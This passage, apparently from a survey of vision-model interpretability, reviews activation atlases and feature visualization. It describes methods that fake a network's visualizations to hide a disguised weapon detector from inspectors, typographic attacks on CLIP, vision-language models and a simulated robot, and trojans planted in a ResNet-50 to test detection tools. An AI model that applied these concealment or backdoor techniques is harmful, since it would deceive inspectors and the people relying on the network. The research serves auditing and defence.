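In the covering task, people got 60% right without help, perhaps because they guessed that the main object mattered. Synthetic images added only seven or eight percentage points, about as much as photographs did. Zimmermann and colleagues took the test themselves and did not find the synthetic images clearly better. These results are a problem for anyone using icons to find spurious cues, because telling grass from cow is this kind of task.

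The pictures are no more helpful for newer networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people about 767 detectors in nine networks. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network for which the researchers tested both. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and synthetic images tended to help less in more accurate networks. One possible reason is that researchers had mostly tuned the synthesis method on InceptionV1. Carter and colleagues therefore worked with a favourable case, and atlases of other networks could well be harder to read.

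### Does a network process icons like photographs?

People might struggle with synthetic images because the images excite a detector in an unusual way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for such responses in an ordinary copy of InceptionV1. They synthesized an image for each class and compared the responses it produced in every layer with the responses to photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 means the responses to the synthetic image and a photograph of its class are as similar as the responses to two photographs of that class. A score of 0 means they are no more similar than the responses to photographs of two different classes.

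In about the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic image of a cat produced responses no more like those to a photograph of a cat than those to a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane. The similarity increased only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such synthetic images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

The result applies less directly to atlases, because the researchers synthesized images for the final classes, whereas an atlas icon has to match an average activation vector in the mapped layer. An atlas could easily report how well each icon matches, as the cosine between the icon's activation vector and the average. But an icon can match well in mixed4c by using colours and textures that the original photographs did not contain, so a viewer who names what the icon looks like may name the wrong thing.

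Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can conclude from extreme examples. Suppose a detector's response ranges from 0 to 10, and a person has seen one image that produces 0 and another that produces 10. If they guess 5 for every other image, they will never be off by more than 5. Without further assumptions, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the person knows the detector is a trained neural network, because detectors with the same two extremes can respond quite differently to other images. This limit applies to the worst case, however, and participants who were right 82% of the time had clearly learned something from the extremes.

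### Faking the pictures

If a network processes synthetic images differently from photographs, someone who controls the network can exploit the difference. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that made a feather detector produce a picture of a donut. Let F be the response of the feather detector, D the response of a donut detector, and E the output of an added classifier that gives 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a very large constant k, the new detector's response is

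A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

The table shows the result for k = 1,000 and invented responses.

| Image | D | F | E | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Synthetic feather | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic donut | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

For photographs, the new detector behaves like the feather detector. But feature visualization starts from noise, where E is 0, so the optimization moves towards a donut. The researchers added such circuits for all 1,000 classes and shuffled the pictures. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier was right more than 99% of the time.

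An inspector could notice the extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by retraining the existing weights. The researchers reshaped the response along the route from the noisy starting image to a target picture, so that every step of the visualization leads towards the target. If q is the current image and t the target, one step in the simplest version gives

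q_new = (1 − a)q + at,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the step size and the strength of the pull. With a = 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, and after 50 steps only about 0.5% is left. During the retraining, a second objective penalizes changes in the response to ordinary photographs.

In ResNet-50, Bareeva and colleagues made the picture for "wolf spider" resemble a Dalmatian with a tennis ball, although it didn't reproduce the whole scene. The model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. They also built a weapon detector that classified every assault rifle as harmless. The picture for the relevant feature originally showed a rifle, which could have alerted an inspector, but after the manipulation it showed a penguin. The manipulated detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless, and it recognized 98.0% of other weapons, compared with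 99.3% before.

Nobody had a reason to tamper with the copy of InceptionV1 that Carter and colleagues mapped, so these attacks do not cast doubt on the baseball or noodle findings. They matter when an inspector examines a network supplied by someone with something to hide. Bareeva and colleagues suggest looking at the photographs that activate a feature most strongly. For the disguised rifle feature, the top 100 test photographs included no penguins. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining such photographs with feature visualizations, but note that others have found ways to manipulate which photographs are selected. They advise using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it.

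### Newer ways of drawing the pictures

Several groups have tried to make synthetic images more natural. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) describes MACO, a method that treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. It fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs, so the optimization can only shift the waves.

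Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, go further and use real photographs as a guide. For a given neuron, they collect the pieces of training photographs that excite it most. They then adjust the synthetic image until its responses in several layers have a spread of values similar to that of the real pieces. This discourages repeated patterns, which would produce too many high values. They also weight each response by its estimated relevance to the neuron. Otherwise, grass that often appears behind a bird could appear in the image for a beak detector.

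Görgün and colleagues had 42 participants match pictures of inner neurons. Participants gave 120 correct answers out of 126 (95.2%) with VITAL, 112 (88.9%) with MACO and 110 (87.3%) with the older method from *Feature Visualization*. MACO therefore beat the older method by only two answers. VITAL's lead is more convincing, but this test included only synthetic images, and photographs did better in the earlier experiments.

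Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that collecting the most exciting photographs has its own problems. Very strong responses are rare, so a collection with a minimum response consists largely of photographs that barely qualify. A slightly different minimum can then change the collection noticeably. They propose to draw images from the distribution

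q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)),

where p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, s(x) is the response of the feature, and β sets how much the response counts. With β = 0.5, an image whose response is 4 higher becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the other. No sharp cut-off is needed, and for a given average response, no other distribution stays closer to that of natural images.

Zhou and colleagues draw such images with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into realistic pictures. Görgün and colleagues object to generators in general because a viewer cannot tell which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. This objection is serious for spurious cues, because a generator trained on photographs is likely to put water around a shark whether or not the classifier uses the water.

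### Comparing two networks

Carter and colleagues wrote that atlases of different models "aren't comparable", but later that year Gilboa and Gur-Ari used them to study how the width of a network affects what it learns. They made atlases of narrow and wide networks with the same settings and grid size. They then coloured each point by its known class and checked whether the classes split into smaller groups, without trying to match individual cells. Only the wide networks had these smaller groups, such as separate ones for left- and right-facing horses.

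This suggested that wide networks retain more information about their input, and the researchers tested the idea without atlases. They trained networks of different widths to recognize how far a digit had been shifted, giving the narrow networks more layers so that all the networks had about the same number of weights. Then they froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer to name the digit. Width hardly affected how accurately the networks recognized the shift, but wider networks were much better at naming the digit.

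A bottleneck explains part of this improvement, since a layer with fewer neurons than pixels may have to discard information. Accuracy rose quickly until the width reached 784, the number of pixels in an image, and continued to rise, though more slowly, beyond that. A second experiment with photographs gave a similar result. Among networks trained to distinguish aquatic mammals, fish and flowers, wider ones were better at learning the particular kinds within these groups.

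The width study shows that atlases can help to compare networks, at least when the networks differ greatly, the data are simple and the question is about the map's general structure. It does not address Carter and colleagues' complaint about comparing two slightly different models, such as a network before and after a developer retrains it to ignore noodles. Gilboa and Gur-Ari also do not compare networks of the same width trained from different random starting weights, which would show how much two atlases differ by chance.

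They also expect the atlas of an extremely wide network to look as uninterpretable as that of an untrained network, because each activation vector may hardly change during training. The network can still classify well, because its last layer uses only a few of the many available directions. An unreadable atlas therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned nothing.

Using one map for both networks might help with small changes. A developer could feed the same photographs to the old and the new network, group the positions according to the old network's map, and calculate the new network's attributions for the same groups. If the retraining worked, the noodle group would contribute less to "wok" than before. This comparison would not require the icons.

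### What a patch test settles

When pasting an ordinary photograph of noodles into an image changes the network's label from "frying pan" to "wok", the result doesn't depend on whether UMAP placed the noodle vectors sensibly or whether the icon depicted them accurately. With proper controls for what the patch covers, the result would be just as valid if the researchers had thought of noodles without an atlas.

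The test does not show why the patch works, and the reason is still unclear for the baseball. One success also does not establish that the other icons are reliable.

A failed test is harder to interpret, because the icon may have been misleading, the pasted picture may have been a poor example of it, or the cue may have been real but too weak to change the label. Measuring the logits as well as the label would help identify weak cues. If the noodles raised the "wok" logit without making it the highest, the icon would still have shown something the network uses.

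Patch tests also only check ideas that someone has thought to test. An inspector who trusted the penguin picture in the weapon detector would paste in penguins, find little effect and perhaps move on. A single photograph of a rifle would have revealed the fault, but the inspector would have had no reason to try one based on the picture. Inspectors would likewise have no reason to test cues that the sample missed or the averaging hid. To count the faults a visualization method misses, researchers need a network whose faults they already know, so some plant faults on purpose.

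## Igloos, traffic lights and cats: later attacks with pasted objects

To fool InceptionV1 with a baseball, Carter and colleagues had to notice an odd icon, work out what it showed and find a picture to paste. Over the next three years, other researchers automated more and more of this work. Some also tested the same altered picture on several networks, which helps to show whether a fault comes from the training photographs or is peculiar to one network.

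### Describing neurons with formulas

A person has to interpret the icons in an activation atlas. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated interpretation by having a computer write a formula for each neuron, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes such as corridors and kitchens, and looked at the 512 neurons in its last layer before the classification.

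The vocabulary came from a set of scene photographs in which people had outlined and named what was visible. It contains 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. For each neuron, the computer marked the places in the photographs where the response was among the neuron's strongest 0.5%. It then compared this area with the area that a formula describes, using a score called intersection over union:

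IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of the areas).

Suppose a neuron's area has 100 pixels, and 80 of them show water. If the photographs contain 400 pixels of water in total, the formula "water" scores 80/420, or 0.19. If 150 of those water pixels aren't blue, and 75 of these are in the neuron's area, the formula "water AND NOT blue" scores 75/175, or 0.43, so it describes the neuron better.

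There are more than a billion ways to combine three of the 1,105 concepts, so the computer could not try every formula and used beam search instead. It scored the single concepts, kept the best ten, extended each with further concepts, kept the best ten results, and repeated this until the formulas contained ten concepts.

The average score of the best description rose from 0.059 for a single concept to 0.099 for a formula of up to ten concepts. Both scores are low, and Mu and Andreas acknowledge that much of the neurons' behaviour remains unexplained. But the longer formulas can correct a misleading name. One neuron's best single concept was "bullring", but its longer formula showed that it responds to sports fields other than football fields.

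Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons by hand and found that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. The rest detected something coherent, but the formula did not always describe it. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These objects all have vertical rails, but the vocabulary had no word for these, so a person still had to look at the pictures to see what the objects had in common.

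The formulas also cover only the strongest 0.5% of responses, so they can miss things to which a neuron responds more weakly.

### An igloo in a corridor

The neurons' contributions to a logit add up in this layer, as they do in mixed5b, so the weight between a neuron and a class shows how much the neuron counts towards that class. Most of the large weights that Mu and Andreas examined were sensible. For example, neurons for water and foliage support "swimming hole". But one neuron that supports "clean room", a dust-free room used in laboratories and factories, also responds to ice and igloos. When the researchers pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the label changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

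They also changed a label without pasting anything. One of the neurons that support "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue, so they turned the water in a photograph blue, and the label changed to "grotto". Recolouring doesn't cover anything, so the label can't have changed because a patch hid evidence for the original class.

Mu and Andreas then showed the altered photographs to three other networks trained on Places365: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. The blue water led several of the networks to predict "grotto", which they take as a sign of bias in the training photographs. The igloo's effect varied across networks, and they attribute it to a peculiarity of the ResNet-18.

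Carter and colleagues did not make this comparison for the baseball and the shark, though it would have helped show whether the two objects shared neurons by chance.

The conclusions about the igloo and the water are based on a few photographs each, and Mu and Andreas report no success rates like those for the noodles. They varied the size and position of the pasted pictures. The igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small, while a patch meant to change "street" to "fire escape" worked less reliably.

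The same approach works for text. Mu and Andreas wrote formulas for a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron responds to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and counts strongly towards a contradiction. If three women are preparing a meal, it follows that "the ladies are cooking". The researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which may or may not be true, and the network labelled it a contradiction. The word "nobody" has the same role as the noodles in the frying-pan photograph.

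This network also shows that a neuron that is easy to describe isn't necessarily a good one. The scene classifier tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated neurons with high-scoring formulas (a correlation of 0.31), but the sentence network tended to be less accurate on such inputs (−0.60). The formulas for the sentence network were built mainly from words, parts of speech and the overlap between the sentences, and a neuron that follows a simple rule about such things is probably relying on a shortcut.

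### A written word instead of an object

A written word can have the same effect as a pasted object on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP has one part for images and another for text. To classify a photograph, a user lists the possible labels, and CLIP selects the one that best matches the picture.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some neurons in the image part of CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the word "spider". Carter and Schubert joined this project after the atlas article, and Carter made activation atlases of CLIP for it.

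Such a neuron is a shared detector whose inputs need not look alike. It helps the model match images to captions, since text in a photograph often names what the photograph shows. However, it also lets anyone with a pen change the model's label by writing a word. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the research, points out that optimized adversarial patches require more technology than this attack.

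To test these typographic attacks, Goh and colleagues wrote a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. A simple classifier then converted CLIP's activations into ImageNet labels. They counted an attack as successful if the top label became the intended one, and left out photographs that already had that label. The table shows the four attacks for which they list exact success rates. These attacks changed 7% to 8.4% of the pixels.

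| Written text | Intended label | Success rate | How the researchers found the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | Inspecting neurons |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | Trying short class names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | Inspecting neurons |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% | Inspecting neurons |

The best attack reached 97%. These attacks can also change the label to a very different class, while the noodles only had to change it from one kind of pan to another. In one example, the classifier labeled an image of a chihuahua with "pizza" written over it as "pizza", with a probability of 83.7%.

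An automatic search through class names found "shark", but it could not have found "meow" or "$$$", because neither is a class name. The researchers found these by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. For instance, one neuron for piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign.

CLIP also has neurons that suggest a third explanation for why baseballs and sharks might share a detector, besides resemblance and arbitrary sharing. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined". One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which overlap only superficially, in their spelling, and it also responds to many things associated with each of them. The researchers have not ruled out coincidence, but if conjoined neurons are real, a detector could start from a resemblance and still respond to things that look nothing alike.

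### Written labels and newer models

Misleading words also distract people. When a word spells one colour but is printed in another, they take longer to name the colour of the ink and make more mistakes. CLIP cannot take longer over a difficult picture, and Goh and colleagues found that it had a very high error rate on this task.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested many models on real handwriting. They took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word, and made a copy of each photograph with the word covered. The models had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so random guessing would score 50%.

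| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

This version of CLIP did worse than random guessing because it chose the written word more often than the object. Across 99 models of the same general type, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. With the word visible, models with the same design scored from 68.4% to 91.8%, depending on which collection of captioned pictures they had learned from.

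The other models in the table combine an image encoder with a large language model. Both LLaVA models use the same encoder, a version of CLIP that scored only 33.9% on its own, but the larger model was far more accurate. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a better language model can partly compensate for a weak encoder. However, the Llama model did worse than the larger LLaVA model, despite being larger still. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, lost only about 8 and 3 points respectively.

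Smaller open models can still be easy to mislead. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B on 600 pictures with misleading text. The models' average accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 88.9% on the same pictures without the text.

The researchers then altered the text to find out which of its properties affected accuracy. Changing its appearance, such as by blurring it, rotating it or using another font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing the text or changing what it said raised accuracy to 86.6%, so the models were responding mainly to the meaning of the words. These controls are more informative than the random noise that Carter and colleagues used, because many of them changed only the suspected cause and kept most other features of the patch.

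Lu and colleagues turned this result into a defence that doesn't need access to the model's internals. Their software replaces suspicious text with an irrelevant word, then with another, and accepts the new answer only if the model gives the same one both times. It corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors the text had caused, and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong.

*Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) uses knowledge of how CLIP processes written words to defend it against misleading text. The method disables the parts of the image encoder that pass on information about the words. It requires no retraining and improved accuracy by up to 19.6% on a set of ImageNet photographs with misleading text.

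A wrong label can have physical consequences if a robot acts on it. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, simulated a household robot that had to fetch an object, and placed stickers with the object's name elsewhere in the home. The stickers misled the robot in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and in some of these it picked up and delivered the wrong object. The robot also stored the wrong label in its map of the home, so the error persisted after the sticker was out of view.

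The figure applies to robots that rely on CLIP in this way. The simulated robot's standard detector does not respond to written words, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to create a design that an attacker could exploit. Because the robot often failed even without stickers, they selected the 59 episodes, from a set of 1,199, in which they could attribute a failure to the sticker.

### A traffic light next to a bee

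In their 2021 study, Casper and colleagues used optimized adversarial patches to suggest which natural objects to paste.

Their patches came from BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images. Brown and colleagues had adjusted the pixels of a patch directly, which tends to produce fine patterns that a person cannot name. Casper and colleagues instead adjusted activations inside the generator, so the patches tended to contain recognizable shapes and objects. If δ is the change to these activations, their algorithm looks for

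δ̂ = arg min_δ E[L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R(A(x, δ, t, l))].

As in Brown and colleagues' formula, A is the photograph x with the patch transformed by t and pasted at location l, and E is an average over photographs, locations and transformations. L is large when the classifier C gives the target class y a low probability, and R penalizes fine-grained patterns.

The photographs can all come from one class. If they all show bees and the target class is "fly", the patch shows what makes the classifier, a ResNet-50, mistake a bee for a fly. This is more useful for choosing an object to paste than knowing what supports "fly" in general.

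The patches for making the classifier label bees as flies contained coloured circles, which reminded the researchers of traffic lights. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier labelled the original photograph "bee" with 55% confidence and the altered one "fly" with 97% confidence.

The 97% shows how strong the effect can be but gives little indication of how often it occurs. For each of these attacks, Casper and colleagues tried 50 photographs and presented the six in which the probability of the target class rose most. They reported average confidence only for those six.

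The original class matters too. When the researchers optimized patches to turn traffic lights into flies, the patches looked different from those for bees. They noted in their 2022 paper that the natural pictures they then tried did not fool the classifier. So the classifier doesn't simply associate traffic lights with flies. A traffic light changes the label to "fly" when there is a bee in the picture, probably because "bee" and "fly" already have similar scores. Similarly, the baseball worked next to an animal that resembles a shark in other ways.

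### Elephants and the atlas-inspired baseline

The generated patches also suggested that adding something blue could make the classifier label an Indian elephant as an African one, and pasting in a blue object confirmed it. Perhaps the training photographs of African elephants show more open sky, which someone could check by counting the photographs with open sky in each class.

The atlas-inspired method had yielded nothing useful for these elephants. Casper and colleagues had synthesized six images for each class by maximizing the classifier's output for that class. The images for the African elephant were no bluer than those for the Indian elephant. When they did the same for bees and flies, the images for "fly" contained only limited hints of traffic lights.

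However, this method lacked most of the components of an atlas. It used no activation vectors from photographs, no map, and no plot separating the features that favour one class from those that favour the other. The comparison is evidence that synthesizing images of whole classes is a poor way to find such cues, but a real atlas might still have revealed the blue.

Casper and colleagues point out that feature visualization has a more general disadvantage here. It shows what is typical of the target class, regardless of what the original photograph contains. An atlas has the same limitation.

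The generated patches for "barbershop" had the stripes of a barber's pole, which is reasonable, but those for "bikini" showed a particular type of skin, which is a more troubling association. OpenAI had this kind of problem in mind when it compared the noodles with bias.

### Training on the patches

Casper and colleagues also tested whether extra training could make the network more resistant. They chose five pairs of similar classes, including all three pairs that Carter and colleagues had tested with patches. For each pair, they made 1,024 images and added generated attack features to half of the images in each class, so that the network couldn't identify a class just by noticing an added feature. They then trained the network to tell the two classes apart.

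| Pair of classes | Average gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Great white shark and grey whale | 39 |
| Frying pan and wok | 47 |
| Scuba diver and snorkel | 49 |

The average gain across all five pairs and three kinds of attack was 42 points. This is large, but the network only had to choose between two classes, and the attack features came from the generator. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a photograph of noodles would still fool the retrained network. Testing this would have been easy and would have indicated whether the training removed the association with noodles or only the response to generated patches.

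### Replacing the person's guess

In the bee example, a person still had to look at the coloured circles and think of a traffic light. In 2022, Casper and colleagues automated this step with SNAFUE ("Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings"), a method that searches a large collection of ordinary pictures for ones that affect the network in the same way as the generated patches.

The search starts with an original class and a target class. The computer generates 30 patches that make a ResNet-18 network mistake photographs of the original class for the target class, and keeps the ten most effective. It then feeds these ten patches and 265,457 natural pictures through the same network and records each one's embedding, the list of its activations in the last layer before the classification. (The sizes the paper lists for the individual picture collections add up to 20,000 fewer.)

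Next, the computer weights each entry in the embeddings by how consistent it is across the ten generated patches. The weight is 1 − v, where v is the entry's standard deviation divided by its mean, or zero if v is greater than 1. For example, if there were only three patches, a neuron with the responses 4, 5 and 6 would have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so its weight would be 0.8. A neuron with the responses 0, 0 and 9 would have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 5.2, so its weight would be zero. This weighting emphasizes what the successful patches share, much as averaging the vectors in an atlas cell preserves what those vectors have in common. More effective patches also get more weight.

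The computer then measures the cosine between each natural picture's embedding and each weighted patch embedding, and keeps the 300 pictures most similar to any of the patches. It excludes pictures for which the target class is among the network's top ten predictions, because pasting in something that already resembles a wok would reveal little. Finally, it pastes each of the 300 pictures at random positions into 50 photographs of the original class, and keeps the ten pasted pictures that most raise the probability of the target class.

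Comparing embeddings saves a lot of work. Pasting every natural picture into 50 photographs would produce more than 13 million images for each pair of classes, while 300 pictures produce only 15,000. The embeddings of the natural pictures can also be reused for every pair. Generating the patches takes most of the computing time.

### Repeating the atlas attacks

Of the nine earlier ImageNet attacks that this search reproduced, three came from the atlas article, three from the 2021 study by Casper and colleagues and three from a 2022 study by Hernandez and colleagues. (They did not count the igloo, because the network that Mu and Andreas fooled had learned from a different collection.)

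Reproducing all nine is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers gave the computer the pairs of classes to examine. In a broader test, the search found at least one picture that fooled the network on at least one photograph for all but one of 5,000 pairs of similar classes. It was therefore almost certain to find a picture that worked for the grey whale and the shark.

Most of these pictures resemble the earlier ones, and the resemblance is more meaningful because the computer had no access to an atlas and searched a different network from the one Carter and colleagues had mapped. Where the objects match, the confusion is unlikely to be a quirk of one network, although the igloo confusion seems to have been. The search also found features that the earlier studies had not mentioned.

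### Similar and dissimilar classes

In the broader test, 6.9% of the natural pictures worked at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of the pieces cut from real photographs of the target class. Pictures of other things were therefore about two thirds as likely to work that often as pieces of the target.

The researchers tested the pictures on the same 50 photographs the computer had used to select them, so the success rates are probably a little too high. But the pieces of real photographs went through the same selection, so the comparison is fair. The best picture for each pair worked at least half the time for 963 of the 5,000 pairs (19.3%).

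To test dissimilar classes, Casper and colleagues paired ten kinds of clothing with ten classes of traffic-related objects, such as "street sign" and "garbage truck". They had in mind vehicles that fail to detect pedestrians. Only one of the 1,000 natural pictures worked at least half the time. More than half worked on at least one photograph, including at least one picture for 87 of the 100 pairs.

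The generated patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs even for these pairs. A patch can thus make the network confuse a sweatshirt with a garbage truck, but the search found hardly any natural pictures that do. Casper and colleagues leave open whether few natural pictures can overcome such a large difference in scores or the search missed the ones that can.

### Cats, children and what the search misses

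Pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope tends to change the label to "carton", and pasting one into a picture of a photocopier can change it to "printer". Pasting young children into a picture of a bicycle built for two changes the label to "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute the envelope and bicycle errors to biased training photographs. That seems plausible, since people like to photograph cats in cardboard boxes and children on tricycles, but as with the noodles, confirming it would require counting the training photographs.

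Other attempts failed. For "hippopotamus" and "Indian elephant", the search returned pictures of African elephants. These passed the filter because "Indian elephant" was not among the network's ten best guesses for them, but they hardly reveal a surprising association. For "damselfly" and "dragonfly", the ten pictures had so little in common that the researchers could not tell what the network was responding to.

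The search can also miss a cue. It cannot find noodles if the collection of natural pictures contains none, and it may overlook them even if they are there. Generating more patches did not solve this. On 100 random pairs, the natural pictures worked about equally well whether the computer had made 4 patches or 64, probably because the patches were so alike. Fewer patches take less computation, but their similarity suggests that they may all exploit the same weakness and leave others undiscovered. Screening more natural pictures did improve the results.

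A person still had to look at the ten pictures and work out what they had in common, so Casper and colleagues tried to automate this step too. A captioning program described each picture, and ChatGPT summarized the ten captions. It correctly identified cats and children. For a set of black and white objects it answered "birds", and for red and orange cars it mentioned the vehicles but not their colour, which may be what makes them work against "fiddler crab". It found no common theme in a set of pictures with parallel lines. The researchers concluded that a person was clearly better at this. But ChatGPT had only the captions, so it could not identify the colour of the cars if the captions left it out. Current models can take the pictures themselves as input.

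## Forks labelled as cicadas: testing visualization tools on planted faults

The automated search found cats, children and many other things that change a network's label, but nobody knows what share of the network's faults it missed. Researchers can measure this by planting faults, known as trojans or backdoors. They train a network to give a wrong label whenever a particular feature, the trigger, is in the picture, and then check whether a visualization tool leads people to that trigger.

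*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests visualization tools on twelve trojans planted in a single ResNet-50. The tools include several methods related to activation atlases, but not activation atlases themselves.

### Twelve trojans in one network

The researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for two more passes through the photographs, with some of them altered or relabelled. For the patch trojans, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, at a random position. For the style trojans, they used software to redraw the whole photograph in the colours and textures of another image, such as one of elephant skin. For the natural-feature trojans, they changed only the labels. For example, they used a pretrained detector to find training photographs that contained a fork, and relabelled them "cicada".

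| Type | Triggers and planted labels | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | smiley emoji → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | jaguar → vizsla; elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin | 82.0–100% |
| Natural feature | fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → cellphone; donut → spoonbill | 30.8–42.8% |

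Four of the triggers are meant to work on only one class. For every wallet with a green star, the researchers also pasted the star into a photograph of something else and kept the correct label. The network therefore had to learn the combination of star and wallet.

Planting the faults took few photographs, about 1 in 3,000 for each patch or style trojan and 1 in 1,500 for each natural feature. At the higher rate, about 850 of the 1.28 million training photographs contained a fork and were labelled "cicada". The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

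An inspector might find the fork without any visualization. If forks are equally common in the 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 photographs contain one, and the network should label about ten of these "cicada". Someone who looked through all the pictures mislabelled "cicada" could well notice the forks. This would not work for the smiley emoji, which ordinary photographs hardly ever contain.

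### A trigger in plain view

In one experiment, Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency tools, which mark the parts of a picture that matter most to a network's answer. They gave each tool an unrealistic advantage by running it on 100 photographs that already contained the trigger, a pasted patch. They then measured how well the marked pixels matched the patch's position. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which marks outlines and ignores the network.

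Only one tool, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and measures how much the output changes. Five other tools did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. Occlusion may have done well partly because a pasted patch is compact and easy to cover. Casper and colleagues point out that it works poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

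### What 1,000 people recognized

The main experiment tested nine methods that have no access to pictures with the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualization, two for the logit of the target class and two for inner neurons. A fifth, TABOR, is meant to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a small patch that produces the planted label. The other four were optimized adversarial patches, SNAFUE, and two methods that create patches with an image generator.

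The researchers surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Each of nine groups saw pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning.

No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. SNAFUE, the two generator methods, and one version of feature visualization for the target class did best. The group that saw all the pictures did slightly better still, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method was generally successful at revealing the style triggers.

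Even these scores probably overstate how well the tools work, because someone inspecting a real network has no list of eight options to choose from. A picture can also resemble the right option more than the others without resembling it much. Casper and colleagues suspect that this happened with TABOR on some style triggers, since its pictures looked essentially like random noise.

In a separate run, the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection of pictures that SNAFUE searched. The actual trigger was among SNAFUE's ten best pictures in only two of the four cases.

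Pictures of inner neurons helped people less than pictures of the target class. This is a bad sign for atlases, which also depict inner layers. Casper and colleagues think this is because networks mostly recognize a trigger through several neurons together, and because many of the neurons they visualized had little to do with the trigger. The first reason applies less to atlases, whose icons depict combinations of neurons.

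How the researchers selected the neurons may also have contributed. They ran validation photographs through the network, doubled the response of one neuron at a time in the layer before the logits, and kept the ten whose doubling raised the target class's logit most on average. If a neuron's response is a and its weight for the class is w, doubling the response adds aw to the logit. This is the neuron's attribution, calculated essentially as in an atlas of the last layer.

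Suppose one neuron has an average response of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2, so doubling its response adds 0.1. Another neuron has a weight of 2 but responds only to smiley emojis. Its response to clean photographs is 0, so doubling it adds nothing and the neuron would not be selected, even though it is the one that matters. An atlas made from clean photographs would miss it for the same reason.

### The 2024 competition

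The researchers then invited others to improve on these results in a competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, give 49% as the best earlier result and describe four new methods. The competition's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, lists Jieun Yun's team first, with a new record, followed by Hayden Moore's team, Angus Nicolson, and the pair Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow.

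Yun's team improved one of the generator methods from 2023. Moore's team optimized a patch, had CLIP describe it in words, and used a diffusion model to redraw it as a more realistic picture. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, list the share of participants who recognized each trigger with this second method:

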